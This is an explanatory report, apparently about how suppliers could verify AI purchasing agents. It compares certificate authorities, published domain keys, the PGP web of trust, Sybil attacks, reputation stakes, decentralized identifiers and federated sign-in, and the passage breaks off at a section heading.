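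Constraints on which domains a CA can issue certificates for are hard to add later, because commercial CAs want to sell to customers everywhere. The standard procedure for checking chains also doesn't require software to apply constraints in the root certificate. Microsoft's contracts restrict some government CAs to their own countries' domains, but Purushothaman and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft's software enforced those restrictions.

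A browser maker can instead write the limit into its own code. In 2014, a failure at India's National Informatics Centre produced false certificates for Google and Yahoo domains. Google's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2014) reports that the Indian authority responsible found that the centre's issuance process had been compromised. Google then decided to restrict that authority's root certificate to a few domains in Chrome, according to Threatpost's *Google Constrains India CCA Root Cert*.

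Website owners can publish a DNS record that lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their domain. CAs must respect the record, but browsers don't check it, so it doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a CA's key.

Constraints may suit agents better than they suited websites. The manufacturer could run an intermediate CA limited to manufacturer.example and issue certificates to short-lived agents as often as needed, but the CA could not impersonate anyone else. A new root of trust could require such limits from the start, before any customer depended on unconstrained CAs.

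### Why websites adopted certificates

The web PKI spread despite the any-CA weakness, partly because the roots were already in visitors' browsers, so visitors didn't have to do anything. Website owners did have to obtain certificates, which once took money and staff time. Let's Encrypt, run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), removed most of that expense and work. It issued its first publicly trusted certificate in September 2015, free of charge, and ACME let servers obtain and renew certificates automatically.

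Existing devices don't have a new CA's root, so they don't trust its certificates. ISRG's *10 years* (2025) describes how IdenTrust, an established CA, solved this problem for Let's Encrypt with a *cross-signature*. IdenTrust used its own root to vouch for Let's Encrypt, so software that trusted IdenTrust immediately accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates. ISRG says it could not have launched Let's Encrypt otherwise.

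The use of HTTPS, which encrypts web connections and relies on certificates, grew quickly over the next few years. ISRG, using Firefox data, reports that HTTPS rose from below 30% of connections worldwide to around 80% in about five years. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. Free certificates, browser warnings and support from hosting companies arrived at about the same time, so these figures can't show how much each contributed.

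While unencrypted sites were common, Chrome only labelled them "Not Secure", which DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* as the strongest warning possible without disrupting people's browsing. Since October 2026, Chrome has by default asked all users for permission before making an unencrypted connection to a public site. In an earlier trial, the median user saw fewer than one such request a week. Suppliers could do the same with unsigned orders by first marking them for extra review, then refusing them only once most buyers' agents sign them.

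Two related systems, S/MIME and DANE, have mostly lacked such enforcement. S/MIME uses certificates to sign email, and major mail programs have supported it for decades. But they still deliver unsigned mail, so senders gain little by signing. DANE lets a domain owner publish its server's key in DNS, with signatures protecting the DNS records. It could have reduced the any-CA weakness, but no major browser checks DANE records, and few website owners have had a reason to publish them. DANE has done better between mail servers, where some operators check the records.

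Free issuance also concentrated the market. According to W3Techs, Sectigo led in January 2016 with a 40.7% share. On November 11, 2026, Let's Encrypt had 67.5%, GlobalSign 22.1% and Sectigo 4.6%. The figures for the years between are misleading. They show IdenTrust falling from 55.3% in January 2024 to 0.1% a year later, probably because W3Techs had been counting Let's Encrypt's certificates under IdenTrust's root.

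Concentrating certificate issuance in a few CAs does not fix the weakness that any CA can sign for any domain, because even a CA with almost no customers can still do so. It also makes many websites depend on one organization. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt was serving more than 700 million websites by late 2025. A long outage would interrupt certificate renewals for all of them.

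### The end of public client certificates

The supplier also needs to check the purchasing agent, and TLS, the protocol underneath HTTPS, can do this too. In *mutual TLS*, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the key. Companies often use this between their own systems, though it remains rare on websites meant for people (Shittu, Shubert and colleagues, *Understanding Student Experiences with TLS Client Authentication*, 2026). Public CAs have long issued certificates that work for both servers and clients, so the manufacturer could have given its agent one for purchasing.manufacturer.example.

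That option is being phased out. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires website certificates issued on or after March 15, 2027 under roots in Chrome's store to be valid only for identifying servers. Early this year, Google postponed the deadline from June 15, 2026, as Callan and Soroko (2026) recount on their podcast. DigiCert will stop including client authentication in its public website certificates on March 1, 2027. CAs may still issue client certificates from other roots, but a supplier's software would have to trust those roots separately.

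Google wants each root to serve a single purpose, and Hurst agrees. The web took years longer to retire SHA-1, a weak algorithm, because some payment terminals relied on the same roots as websites and couldn't be upgraded.

But Hurst argues in Unmitigated Risk's *The WebPKI and Client Authentication Are at a Crossroads* that the change exposes a gap. A private CA is the right choice inside a company and works among a few known partners, but it fails at scale because no organization can install trust anchors in advance for everyone whose software might contact it. One of his examples is a manufacturer's procurement system querying a supplier's inventory, and he expects AI agents to make such contacts much more common. If public client certificates for machines return, he wants them to come from dedicated CAs and identify services by domain name or web address.

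Demand for public client certificates is harder to establish. In March 2026 Nick France of Sectigo asked members of the CA/Browser Forum which systems need them. The discussion (France 2026, *Client Authentication*) produced a few cases, including domain registries and a European agency that protects access to critical infrastructure. An employee of the telecom company Telia said that its customers use the certificates to identify partners and would otherwise have to run their own CAs, which would be less well protected. Hurst himself called the list of use cases thin and took no position on whether the Forum should write rules.

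France also observed that many systems accept any certificate from a suitable issuer without checking the name in it, which makes the certificates little more than "glorified bearer tokens". A supplier with such a system would take orders from anyone able to get such a certificate. Another participant asked who would speak for relying parties if the Forum wrote rules for client certificates. Browser makers represent relying parties for website certificates, but suppliers have no obvious equivalent.

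### Private CAs, agent CAs and published keys

The manufacturer and the supplier could each install the other's private CA as a trust anchor. Each firm would then decide for itself whom to trust, and outside CAs could not interfere. But the two firms would have to exchange the anchors before the first order, through a channel both already trusted. The work also grows quickly with the number of firms, because connecting every pair among *n* firms takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 exchanges, or 499,500 for 1,000 firms.

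A shared CA would reduce this to one anchor per firm. DigiCert operates such a CA, X9 PKI, under the rules of a financial standards body. DigiCert's *CA/Browser Forum 11-20-2025* (2025) reports that Chrome's team mentioned X9 as a good alternative for mutual TLS, though DigiCert has an obvious interest in saying so. Hurst sees X9 as evidence of real demand but considers it too specific to one sector to solve the general problem.

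No software would initially trust a new CA that issued agent certificates like those in Sharif's draft. The new CA probably couldn't solve this as Let's Encrypt did, by getting a CA that browsers already trusted to cross-sign it. Google's policy requires new intermediates under the roots in Chrome's store to serve only websites, so a CA that cross-signed an agent CA from one of those roots would risk having the root removed from Chrome. The agent CA would have to find a cross-signer whose roots are outside Chrome's store or persuade each maker of order-processing software to trust it.

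Publishing an agent's public key under a domain name avoids the need for a new CA. The operator puts the key on its own website, and the recipient fetches it over HTTPS. During the fetch, the recipient's software is the client and the operator's website is the server, so an ordinary website certificate is enough and Chrome's deadline doesn't matter.

Several schemes anchor agents to domain names. In Web Bot Auth, under development at the IETF, an agent signs its web requests and points to the site that publishes its key. A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for communication between agents, uses *agent cards*, files that give an agent's address and describe its skills. The operator can sign these cards. AID (Agent Identity & Discovery) puts an agent's address in a DNS record, optionally with a public key. Agent cards and AID mainly help a caller find and check the agent it is about to contact, so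 they would be more useful to the manufacturer than to the supplier. Web Bot Auth is the closest fit for checking an incoming order.

### Checking the purchasing agent's order

With a scheme like Web Bot Auth, the check could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer generates a key pair for the agent and publishes the public key in a file at a standard address on manufacturer.example.
2. The agent sends the order with a signature and a pointer to that domain. The signature covers the supplier's address, a digest (a short fingerprint) of the order, a random number and an expiry time a few minutes away.
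3. The supplier's software fetches the key file over HTTPS and checks the certificate for manufacturer.example up to a root in its own store.
4. The software finds the agent's key in the file and verifies the signature.
5. It computes the digest of the order it received and compares the two. It also rejects the order if the time has run out or the random number has appeared before.

The supplier would have to require the digest. Web Bot Auth was developed to recognize crawlers and other automated visitors to websites, and its minimum signature covers the receiving site's address but not the message's contents. Without the digest, the supplier could identify the sender but would have no signed evidence of what they ordered.

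An order that passes every step came from the holder of a key that manufacturer.example was publishing when the supplier looked. The supplier still has to connect the domain to a company, because a fraudster could register manufacturer-orders.example, publish a key there and pass every step. Domain names are unique, unlike company names, so the supplier can look up the manufacturer in a trade directory and compare the domain listed there. The supplier would also need a spending token, because the key file doesn't specify what the agent may buy.

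### What published keys inherit from domain names

Anyone who takes over the manufacturer's domain also takes over its agents' identities. An attacker who steals the password to the company's domain registration account could point manufacturer.example at another server, pass a CA's domain check and publish a new agent key. The supplier's check would succeed, and no CA would have broken a rule. An attacker might also get a certificate by briefly diverting a CA's traffic. CAs now have to repeat the domain check from several places on the internet, which makes this attack harder but doesn't help when the attacker controls the DNS records.

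Employees are a risk too. HTTP-01 is popular because it is convenient to prove control of a domain by adding a file to its website, but the same method would let anyone who can add files to the company website create a purchasing agent. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by publishing the keys on a separate subdomain that only a few people can edit.

Domains also change hands. Suppose the manufacturer rebrands and lets manufacturer.example lapse. A stranger could register the name, publish a key and send orders to suppliers that still have the domain on an approved list. Hurst points out that CAs can't monitor for such changes, so no one should trust the link between a name and a key for longer than the certificate's lifetime.

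When a domain changes hands, published keys work better than client certificates. The former owner's agents fail the check as soon as the new owner replaces the key file and suppliers' saved copies expire, whereas a client certificate would stay valid until its expiry date. But the check wouldn't alert a supplier to the new owner. The supplier would have to record which company was behind the domain, perhaps by its registration number, and check again from time to time. People who run agents without owning a domain can't use this method unless a provider publishes keys for them.

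The any-CA weakness also affects published keys, but less severely. If suppliers accepted public client certificates, an attacker with a stolen CA key could issue one for manufacturer.example and present it with an order. With published keys, the attacker must also divert the supplier's connection while it fetches the key file, which is much harder. The supplier's software could still be slow to reject a compromised CA. The major browsers blocked eMudhra's intermediates within days, but *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* warns that many other programs don't use revocation data and need a software update. An order-processing system that fetches agents' keys could easily be one of these programs.

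## The PGP web of trust

A compromised CA can endanger a supplier that never chose to rely on it. PGP's web of trust avoids this problem by letting each user decide whose signatures count. Phil Zimmermann, PGP's creator, described the idea in the 1992 manual for version 2.0. Each user would collect signatures from several acquaintances, hoping that any recipient would trust at least one or two of the signers.

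*PGP User's Guide, Volume I* contrasts this with hierarchies of CAs and recommends PGP to people "who prefer to pack their own parachutes". It also concedes that a central authority suits large, impersonal corporations and government institutions. The manufacturer and the supplier may resemble those organizations more than the groups of friends for whom Zimmermann designed PGP.

### Validity and trust

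PGP distinguishes between a key's validity and trust in its owner. A key is *valid* if it belongs to the person named on it. *Trust* means relying on the key's owner to check other people's keys before signing them, and a person who vouches for others' keys is called an *introducer*. The software determines whether a key is valid, but only the user can assign trust.

The two ratings often differ. You can be certain that a key belongs to a known swindler, and even sign it, without believing anything the swindler signs. An honest friend may also be a poor introducer if she signs keys carelessly. PGP keeps trust ratings private and omits them from exported keys, since few people want their friends to read them.

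GnuPG, a free program that uses the same message format as PGP, applies a simple rule. For a key *K*, let *c* be the number of signatures from fully trusted introducers, *m* the number from marginally trusted ones, and *d* the length of the chain of signatures from the user's own key to *K*. Only introducers whose own keys are valid count. Under the defaults in GnuPG's *How to change the configuration*, *K* is valid if:

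(*c* ≥ 1 or *m* ≥ 3) and *d* ≤ 5

Any key the user has signed personally is also valid. Zimmermann's early versions were more lenient and by default accepted two marginal signatures in place of a full one.

Suppose the supplier has checked and signed the keys of four firms it deals with. It fully trusts the toolmaker as an introducer, and marginally trusts the haulier, the metal dealer and the packaging firm. Then the manufacturer's key arrives with some signatures.

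| Who has signed the manufacturer's key | Result |
|---|---|
| The toolmaker | Valid |
| The haulier, the metal dealer and the packaging firm | Valid |
| The haulier and the metal dealer | Not valid |
| Fifty firms the supplier has never rated | Not valid |

Now suppose the manufacturer's key is valid and the manufacturer has signed a shipping company's key. That key is still not valid for the supplier, because the supplier has not rated the manufacturer as an introducer. The limit of five steps matters less than it seems to, because a chain stops at the first person whose judgement the user doesn't know, usually after a step or two.

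Nakamoto Institute's *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions* argues against the popular idea that "six degrees of separation" would connect any two PGP users. To rely on a long chain, a user would need some way to judge signatures by strangers, most plausibly through the people who had signed the strangers' keys. Later versions of PGP added trust signatures for this purpose. With one, a user vouches for someone as an introducer, who then acts much like an intermediate CA.

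### Getting a false key accepted

A fraudster can generate a key in the manufacturer's name and try to get the haulier, the metal dealer and the packaging firm to sign it. If all three sign, the supplier's software will mark the false key as valid.

How much protection three signatures give depends on how independent the introducers are. Suppose the fraudster has a 5% chance of deceiving any one of them. If each checks the key separately, the chance of deceiving all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If two sign only because the first did, the chance is one in 20. If the fraudster set up all three firms, or stole their private keys, the attack is certain to work.

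In *How to find and verify a trust path?*, Jägenstedt (2013) asked other GnuPG users whether he could take a shortcut by giving every key in the world marginal trust and requiring *n* signatures, so that an attacker would have to deceive *n* people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, an OpenPGP developer, replied that this would not work because one person can hold many keys.

### Why the web stayed small

The largest group of PGP keys in which signatures connect every key to every other is called the *strong set*. Henk Penning, who charted it for years, counted about 18,000 keys in early 2003, 62,000 at the start of 2018 and 57,500 in May 2019. The set's size is a reasonable measure of how far vouching spread, though it understates PGP's use because many people used PGP without joining the set.

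PGP was hard to use even before users tried to vouch for each other's keys. In the late 1990s, Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar asked 12 experienced email users to play the coordinator of a political campaign, who had to sign and encrypt a secret itinerary with PGP 5.0 and email it to five colleagues. The participants had 90 minutes and could consult the manuals. Only four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Seven tried to encrypt the message with their own public keys, which would have left their colleagues unable to read it.

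Eight of the twelve participants obtained their colleagues' keys, all from a public keyserver. Three of the eight wondered whether the keys were genuine, and one of those three noticed that the campaign manager had signed them all. None used PGP's validity and trust ratings, and most didn't know the web of trust existed. This is about as direct a test of the web of trust as there is, though the sample was small and most of the participants' trouble was with encryption.

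Newer software didn't help much. In a 2015 test of Mailvelope, a browser extension for PGP, nine of ten pairs failed to exchange an encrypted message. BuzzFeed News reports that only one of those nine pairs exchanged keys. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

Vouching properly is also slow. In GnuPG's example of an extensive check, the signer compares key fingerprints in person, inspects a passport and exchanges email to confirm the address. Enthusiasts held key-signing parties to do many checks at once, but people who lived far from other users had few chances to attend. Signers can record how carefully they checked, but by default GnuPG records "no particular claim" and still counts the signature. GnuPG's documentation cites anecdotal evidence that even security-conscious users rarely maintain their web of trust thoroughly.

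In practice, they do something closer to *trust on first use*. The software remembers the first key it sees for an email address and warns the user if a different one appears later. This takes little work and protects established relationships fairly well. It would not help the supplier with a first order, because the first key the supplier sees could be the fraudster's.

Publishing signatures also reduces privacy. Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author, objected that the web of trust publishes a global map of social ties, since a signature implies that two people met on a known date. Companies would have a similar worry, because if the supplier's customers signed its key, competitors could use the signatures to list its customers.

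PGP had no central list of compromised keys. An owner whose private key leaked had to sign a revocation with that key and get it to everyone who might use the matching public key. *PGP User's Guide, Volume I* advises, "You just have to spread the word and hope everyone hears about it." An owner who had lost the private key couldn't revoke it unless they had prepared a revocation in advance. Whitten and Tygar prompted three participants to prepare one. One revoked her working key instead, another revoked a test key, and the third ignored the request.

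### The 2019 keyserver attack

PGP users had long shared keys through the SKS network, a group of volunteer-run keyservers that copied each other's data. Anyone could upload a signature on anyone's key, so that people could vouch for each other without asking permission. The servers never deleted anything, to make it harder for a government or a hacker to remove a key.

In June 2019 somebody used this openness to attack the keys of Gillmor and Robert Hansen, who maintained GnuPG's list of frequently asked questions. According to Neal (2019), the attacker added hundreds of thousands of signatures, so that a download of tens of kilobytes grew to tens of megabytes. Decipher's *OpenPGP Certificate Attack Worries Experts* reports that one key had nearly 150,000. The attack relied on the number of signatures, so they didn't have to be convincing. Valsorda succeeded in importing Gillmor's key, but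 the import took more than ten minutes of processor time, and GnuPG couldn't check 54,614 of the signatures because it didn't have the signers' keys. Hansen warned that importing a poisoned key would probably break a vulnerable installation in ways that were hard to diagnose.

The operators could not simply delete the junk. Gillmor's *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* attributes this to the SKS synchronization design, which relied on all servers holding the same data. Neal concluded that preventing the attack would require redesigning SKS.

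GnuPG's developers instead changed what the program accepts. By default, it now discards other people's signatures when it imports a key from an ordinary keyserver. A newer keyserver, keys.openpgp.org, also left out other people's signatures and listed an email address only after its owner had confirmed it. These changes stopped the flooding, but they also closed the main channel for sharing the signatures that make up the web of trust.

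anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised readers to stop using keyservers and adopt Web Key Directory, in which a domain's owner publishes its users' keys on the domain's own website. GnuPG now looks there by default when it needs a key for a new email address. PGP users who do this rely on domain names and website CAs, as the supplier would when fetching an agent's key from manufacturer.example.

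Gillmor (2023), in *Abuse-Resistant OpenPGP Keystores*, traces the problem to keystores that let any third party add a signature with any content to any key. One remedy is to publish a third party's signature only after the key's owner approves it. This works for endorsements, which owners want to show, but it would not work for a record of complaints about purchasing agents, because a dishonest operator would approve only the praise.

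### Debian and the Linux kernel

The web of trust has worked much better among software developers. Roughly a thousand volunteer developers maintain Debian, a version of Linux. A new developer normally needs signatures from at least two existing developers, and must also go through an application process that reviews their past work. A small team maintains the project's official keyring, and Debian's servers accept a new package only if someone with a suitable key in that keyring has signed it.

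The keyring team can also make decisions for the whole project. At the start of 2015, it removed keys that were no longer long enough to be safe. Their owners could not upload packages until they had a stronger key in the keyring. In Zimmermann's design, each user would have had to notice the weak keys and stop using them.

Linux kernel developers came to rely more on signed keys after attackers broke into kernel.org, the project's main site, in 2011. The project publishes and maintains a collection of developers' keys. It advises maintainers to combine trust on first use with the web of trust, and to look for paths of signatures from project leader Linus Torvalds to an unfamiliar key.

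When the poisoned keys appeared, Hansen (2019), in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, was concerned for people without technical skills. He was not worried about the kernel developers, whom he described as technically savvy, close-knit and largely self-sufficient.

Both projects have membership rules and someone who keeps the list of keys up to date, and their members work together for years and can see each other's code. Debian uses signatures as evidence when admitting members, but the right to upload depends on the keyring. A server checks a new package against that keyring instead of searching for a chain of acquaintances. This is closer to a small CA with an unusually demanding admissions process than to a web formed by everyone's private choices.

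### Could agents do the vouching?

Much of what held PGP back was the effort it required from people, and software could remove most of that. The supplier's system could verify thousands of signatures, check for revocations every hour and never confuse a public key with a private one. It could also sign a customer's key automatically after, say, ten paid orders. The supplier would then be vouching from first-hand experience, as signers were meant to do under PGP's manual, and nobody would have to inspect a passport.

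But part of that effort also made the web of trust secure. In the table above, fifty signatures from unrated firms don't help validate the manufacturer's key, because a person at the supplier has to decide which introducers to trust. If an agent instead assigns trust by a rule, such as "trust any firm that three trusted firms have signed", a fraudster can satisfy the rule.

The computer scientist John Douceur gave the general argument in 2002. He called the attack a *Sybil attack*, after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Applied to the supplier, it runs as follows:

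1. The supplier knows other parties only through the messages they send, so it cannot see whether two identities belong to the same party.
2. Creating another identity costs almost nothing.
3. No authority ensures that each party has only one identity.
4. The supplier accepts a new identity once *q* identities that it already accepts have vouched for it.
5. Therefore, a fraudster who gets *q* identities accepted can use them to add as many more as they like.

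With GnuPG's marginal signatures, *q* is 3. Raising it to 10 makes the attack harder to start but doesn't limit it once it has started. A fraudster may not need to create the first *q* identities, since they could bribe or hack firms the supplier already accepts.

The second premise looks the easiest to attack, and Douceur considered making each identity prove that it had real computing power. If the supplier tests every identity at the same time, a fraudster with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as about 1,000 participants. If the tests happen at different times, the fraudster can reuse the same computers for each test and create unlimited identities. He concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

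The second premise is more plausible for agents than it was for people. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. The supplier can still avoid the argument's conclusion by rejecting the fourth premise and choosing its introducers by hand. This is practical for a few dozen trading partners but doesn't help with a buyer whom none of them knows.

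### Reputation scores and stakes

A reputation score is also a form of vouching, but it is supposed to predict conduct, whereas a PGP signature only links a key to a name. Suppose a marketplace for agents shows the average rating from past transactions. A fraudster could run 500 agents that place small orders with each other, pay promptly and leave top ratings, then use one of them to order $40,000 of housings on credit. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, one vote per agent would have given the average person behind the agents about 88 votes.

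A genuine record of good work can also mislead. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on xz, a widely used compression program, for more than two years before adding a backdoor in 2024. Ramil and colleagues describe a faster version for agents, in which an operator registers a valid identifier, builds up a high reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. They also object to systems that settle disputes by voting afterwards, because a single bad action can drain a pool of funds immediately.

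Supporters of open reputation systems usually reply that identities should cost something, for example through an entry fee. If each identity cost $100, the 500 agents would cost $50,000, which is more than the housings are worth. But honest operators also run many short-lived agents and would pay the same fee for each. Charging once per operator would be fairer, but someone would then have to establish which agents share an operator, which the fee was supposed to make unnecessary.

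Another way is a stake, a deposit that the operator loses if its agent cheats. Let *S* be the stake, *g* the gain from cheating on one order and *k* the number of orders the agent can place before anyone complains. Leaving aside the fraudster's other costs, cheating pays if:

*k* × *g* > *S*

A stake of $50,000 would deter a fraudster from stealing one $40,000 shipment, but not from stealing two at once. Ramil and colleagues propose tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance, which could solve this if each order had its own collateral. But the manufacturer would then have to set aside about $40,000 for a $40,000 order, and might as well pay in advance. Stakes seem better suited to small, frequent transactions, such as paying for data, where the deposit can be much larger than anything an agent could steal before someone noticed.

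Someone also has to decide when an operator loses its stake. Software can detect a missed payment on a shared ledger, but it can't easily check whether 5,000 housings were defective. The two firms would need an arbitrator they both accept, so a stake doesn't remove the need for a trusted third party.

### Decentralized identifiers and the NANDA index

Many proposals for agents use *decentralized identifiers* (DIDs). The owner of a DID typically creates it from a public key, without asking a registrar. The identifier leads to a document that lists the owner's keys and the addresses where others can reach the owner. Some DIDs also let an owner prepare a replacement key in advance. Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration suits agents poorly, because operators copy and retire them at machine speed across platforms that don't trust each other.

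The supplier learns no more from a DID alone than from a signature by an uncertified key, and a fraudster can make a million DIDs. To learn more, the supplier needs a *verifiable credential*, a signed statement about the DID's owner from an issuer the supplier accepts.

Ramil and colleagues are wary of relying on outside issuers because an attacker who compromises one could get it to approve a swapped model. Their design requires each agent to have an accountable human principal, which would make a swarm of agents less useful to an attacker if human identities were hard to fake. But they let people identify themselves with existing accounts or simple DIDs, which are also easy to create in bulk. The design therefore needs stronger proof of who each person is, and that proof again has to come from an issuer.

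In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) accept that conclusion more openly. They propose the NANDA index, a directory for the billions or trillions of agents they expect. Each entry is at most 120 bytes and points to a separate AgentFacts document that lists the agent's capabilities and current addresses. They name Sybil attacks and false claims about capabilities among the threats, and they propose replacing agents' self-descriptions with credentials from approved issuers. The issuers could be companies, industry consortia or certification authorities, each working within a "trust zone" for its field.

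This is a reasonable answer to Douceur, because it drops his third premise and brings authorities back in. It also makes the index only as reliable as its issuers. An entry would help the supplier find the purchasing agent and its credentials, but the supplier would still need to know that the issuer had checked the manufacturer and didn't give credentials to just anyone who paid.

Raskar and colleagues also let trust zones sign for each other, so that a credential from one can be accepted in another. Suppose the supplier accepts issuers in the metalworking zone, and that zone has signed for a logistics zone with looser checks. The supplier could then accept a fraudulent shipping agent because an issuer it has never heard of vouched for it. PGP's manual warned against this kind of inference, using the example that trusting a friend not to lie doesn't mean trusting the President not to lie,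 even if the friend does.

A trade association could instead copy Debian. It might admit a manufacturer after two existing members confirmed that it had paid them on time, list the manufacturer's key, and remove the key if complaints proved justified. Members' agents could then check the list in milliseconds. Creating false firms would be slow and expensive, because each would need to place real orders with members. But the members would have to agree on admission rules and pay someone to enforce them, and the list wouldn't help their agents assess a manufacturer from outside the association.

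## Federated identity

A trade association that vets its members and lists their keys is already close to a federation. Companies and universities have run federations for their staff and students for over twenty years. The record of those federations shows which arrangements attracted members.

### How a federated sign-in works

Suppose for now that the manufacturer is already a customer of the supplier, and its purchasing manager wants to use the supplier's ordering portal with her work account. With OpenID Connect, the sign-in goes as follows:

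1. The portal redirects her browser to the manufacturer's identity provider. The redirect includes the portal's identifier, a return address and a fresh random number.
2. The identity provider authenticates her, for example with a password and a prompt on her phone.
3. The identity provider sends her browser back to the return address with a one-time code. The portal's server exchanges this code for a signed token over a direct connection to the identity provider.
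4. The portal checks the token and lets her in.

The token contains the issuer's address, an identifier for the user, the intended recipient (called the *audience*), an expiry time and the random number from step 1. The portal accepts it only if all of these hold:

Verify(*pk*(identity provider), token, *s*) = accept

issuer = the manufacturer's identity provider

audience = the supplier's portal

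current time < expiry time

random number = the one the portal sent

If the portal skipped the audience check, which is easy to overlook, a dishonest website that the manager also signs in to could use the token it received to enter the supplier's portal as her. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), an older standard still common in companies and universities, works much the same way, but the signed statement itself usually passes through her browser.

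The supplier needs the identity provider's address and public keys beforehand. The identity provider needs the portal's identifier and return address so that it doesn't send codes to an impostor. The supplier must also have decided that this identity provider may vouch only for the manufacturer's employees. That decision is the federation agreement, which is made outside the protocol.

### Passport, OpenID and social login

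Five systems show how much depends on who joins and what they get out of it.

| System | Who joined | What relying parties gained | Who bore the loss from a false sign-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Passport | Microsoft's own sites and a few outside ones | Fewer passwords to manage, but few extra customers | Mostly the relying party |
| OpenID | Many large account providers, few major sites that relied on them | Easier registration | Mostly the relying party |
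| Social login | A few very large providers and many sites and apps | Easier registration and data about users | Mostly the relying party |
| InCommon | US universities, research bodies and their service providers | Proof that a user belongs to a member institution | The relying party, with a known institution to pursue |
| eduGAIN | National university federations | The same, across borders | The same, though often in another country |

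Microsoft launched Passport in 1999 as a single account for the whole web, with Microsoft as the only identity provider. Kim Cameron, Microsoft's identity architect, said in a Microsoft *Q&A* that the system had 250 million users and handled 1 billion authentications a day, but nearly all of this was on Microsoft's own services. eBay and the job site Monster were among its few large outside partners, and a spokesman told IT World Canada that not many eBay users signed in with Passport. Monster left in October 2004. That December, eBay announced that it would leave too, and Microsoft stopped trying to recruit other websites, according to HeraldNet's *Microsoft bails on Passport* (2004).

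Microsoft later explained that users felt it didn't belong in their dealings with other companies. Cameron turned this into a rule, quoted in *The Third Corollary of Identifiers* (2005), that an identity system should disclose information only to parties with "a necessary and justifiable place" in the relationship. Under this rule, Microsoft had a place when people read their Hotmail but not when they bid on eBay.

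OpenID, created in 2005, removed the dependence on a single provider. Users could choose any provider or run their own, and a website could accept them all. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID 2009 Year in Review* (2009) reported more than 1 billion OpenID accounts and over 9 million websites that used OpenID in some way. The website count probably includes many small sites where few people ever logged in with OpenID. A year earlier, according to *On OpenID's Relying Party Adoption "Problem"*, one company had counted about 18,000 relying parties (websites that accept OpenID logins), and a public directory listed 634. *A billion keys, but few locks* (Sun, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2010) also reported a billion accounts but only a few relying parties. It describes OpenID as technically sound and attributes the low adoption to its business model, which gave websites too little reason to accept other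 providers' accounts.

Users were also wary. In studies by the same research group, 40% of users hesitated to release personal information when signing up, and 36% would not use single sign-on for banking, valuable personal information or sites they did not trust. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, who cites these figures in *Can We Fix the Security Economics of Federated Authentication?*, thought their caution was rational.

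Anyone could be an OpenID provider, but a website had no way to judge an unfamiliar one. *OpenID Economics Centers on Relying Parties* (2007) predicted that a limited set of trusted providers would dominate, and noted that a website learned from a provider only that someone had entered the right password there. A few providers did come to dominate, but mostly through their own sign-in services. Facebook, which had about 350 million users at the end of 2009, began accepting OpenID that year while offering other sites its own login. Moore and Landau (2012), in *Economic Tussles in Federated Identity Management*, point out that Facebook shared much more user data with those sites than OpenID could. Google and Apple later offered similar logins.

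OpenID's technology was more successful than the open market in identity providers. OpenID Connect took over OpenID's name and basic idea in 2014, and Google and many employers now use it.

### Why university federations lasted

InCommon is the main federation of US universities. By late 2009 it covered more than 180 institutions and 4 million students, staff and researchers, according to the OpenID Foundation. eduGAIN, which began in 2011, connects about 80 such national federations, so a researcher in Finland can use her university account on a service in Brazil.

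Universities had already checked who their students and staff were, and had their own reasons to close accounts when people left. Publishers needed to know who was a current member, because a journal licence covers a university's members. They often don't need the reader's name, only a signed statement that the reader belongs to a licensed university. By contrast, a shop that accepted a stranger's OpenID account learned little more than it could by asking for an email address.

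Workplace federation has the same advantages. Moore and Landau list Sun Microsystems' outsourced services and the insurer Aetna's medical billing among their successful cases. Benson (2003) argued in *Liability and Federated Identity* that small "circles of trust" could rely on existing business relationships and contracts. Anderson found, though, that even a single company never fully achieved single sign-on, because there was always some new application valuable enough to justify an exception.

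Jisc's *How to Succeed in Federated Identity Management* (2012), from the body that runs the UK's university network, describes a federation as a two-sided market. A service joins only if its users' identity providers have joined, and an identity provider joins only if its users want the services. Universities could start with library subscriptions, which gave both sides a reason to join. Moore and Landau give information sharing among US police agencies as an example of a weaker federation. Agencies whose officers wanted to read other agencies' files gained a lot, while the agencies holding the files took on the risk of a leak. A federation for AI purchasing agents could easily have the same imbalance, since buyers would get access to more suppliers and the suppliers would bear the cost of false orders.

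### Who pays for a false statement

Anderson attributes the failures to identity providers accepting no liability and relying parties gaining little in return for more complexity. His main counterexample is 3D Secure, which lets a cardholder confirm an online payment with a password. He considered its security, usability and privacy poor, but merchants who adopted it paid lower fees and lost less to disputed payments. By his account, it became the most widely deployed single sign-on protocol. Much of the liability shifted to cardholders, so the outcome was not necessarily fair despite the wide adoption.

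Liability can't be the whole explanation. University federations often rule out damages claims between members that rest only on shared membership, and they have grown anyway. Moore and Landau regard unresolved liability as only one of the ways a federated identity system can fail, and they think its importance depends on what is at stake. Little is lost when someone reads a journal article under a false identity. Losses from payments are large but easy to measure, and Moore and Landau consider a clear allocation of responsibility essential in that case. A $40,000 order for valve housings looks much more like a payment than like reading a journal article.

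Agents have one advantage over consumer OpenID because the manufacturer vouching for the agent would also be the customer. It would therefore have more reason to guarantee a purchase than Google, which gains almost nothing when one of its users buys shoes from a stranger. The manufacturer could promise to pay the supplier's costs, up to a stated limit, for any order that carries its valid signature, even if someone had tampered with the agent. That would give the supplier a reason to check credentials, much as 3D Secure did for merchants. A shell company's promise would be worth little, so the federation might need to require a deposit or insurance from companies the supplier doesn't know.

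### The scaling sum

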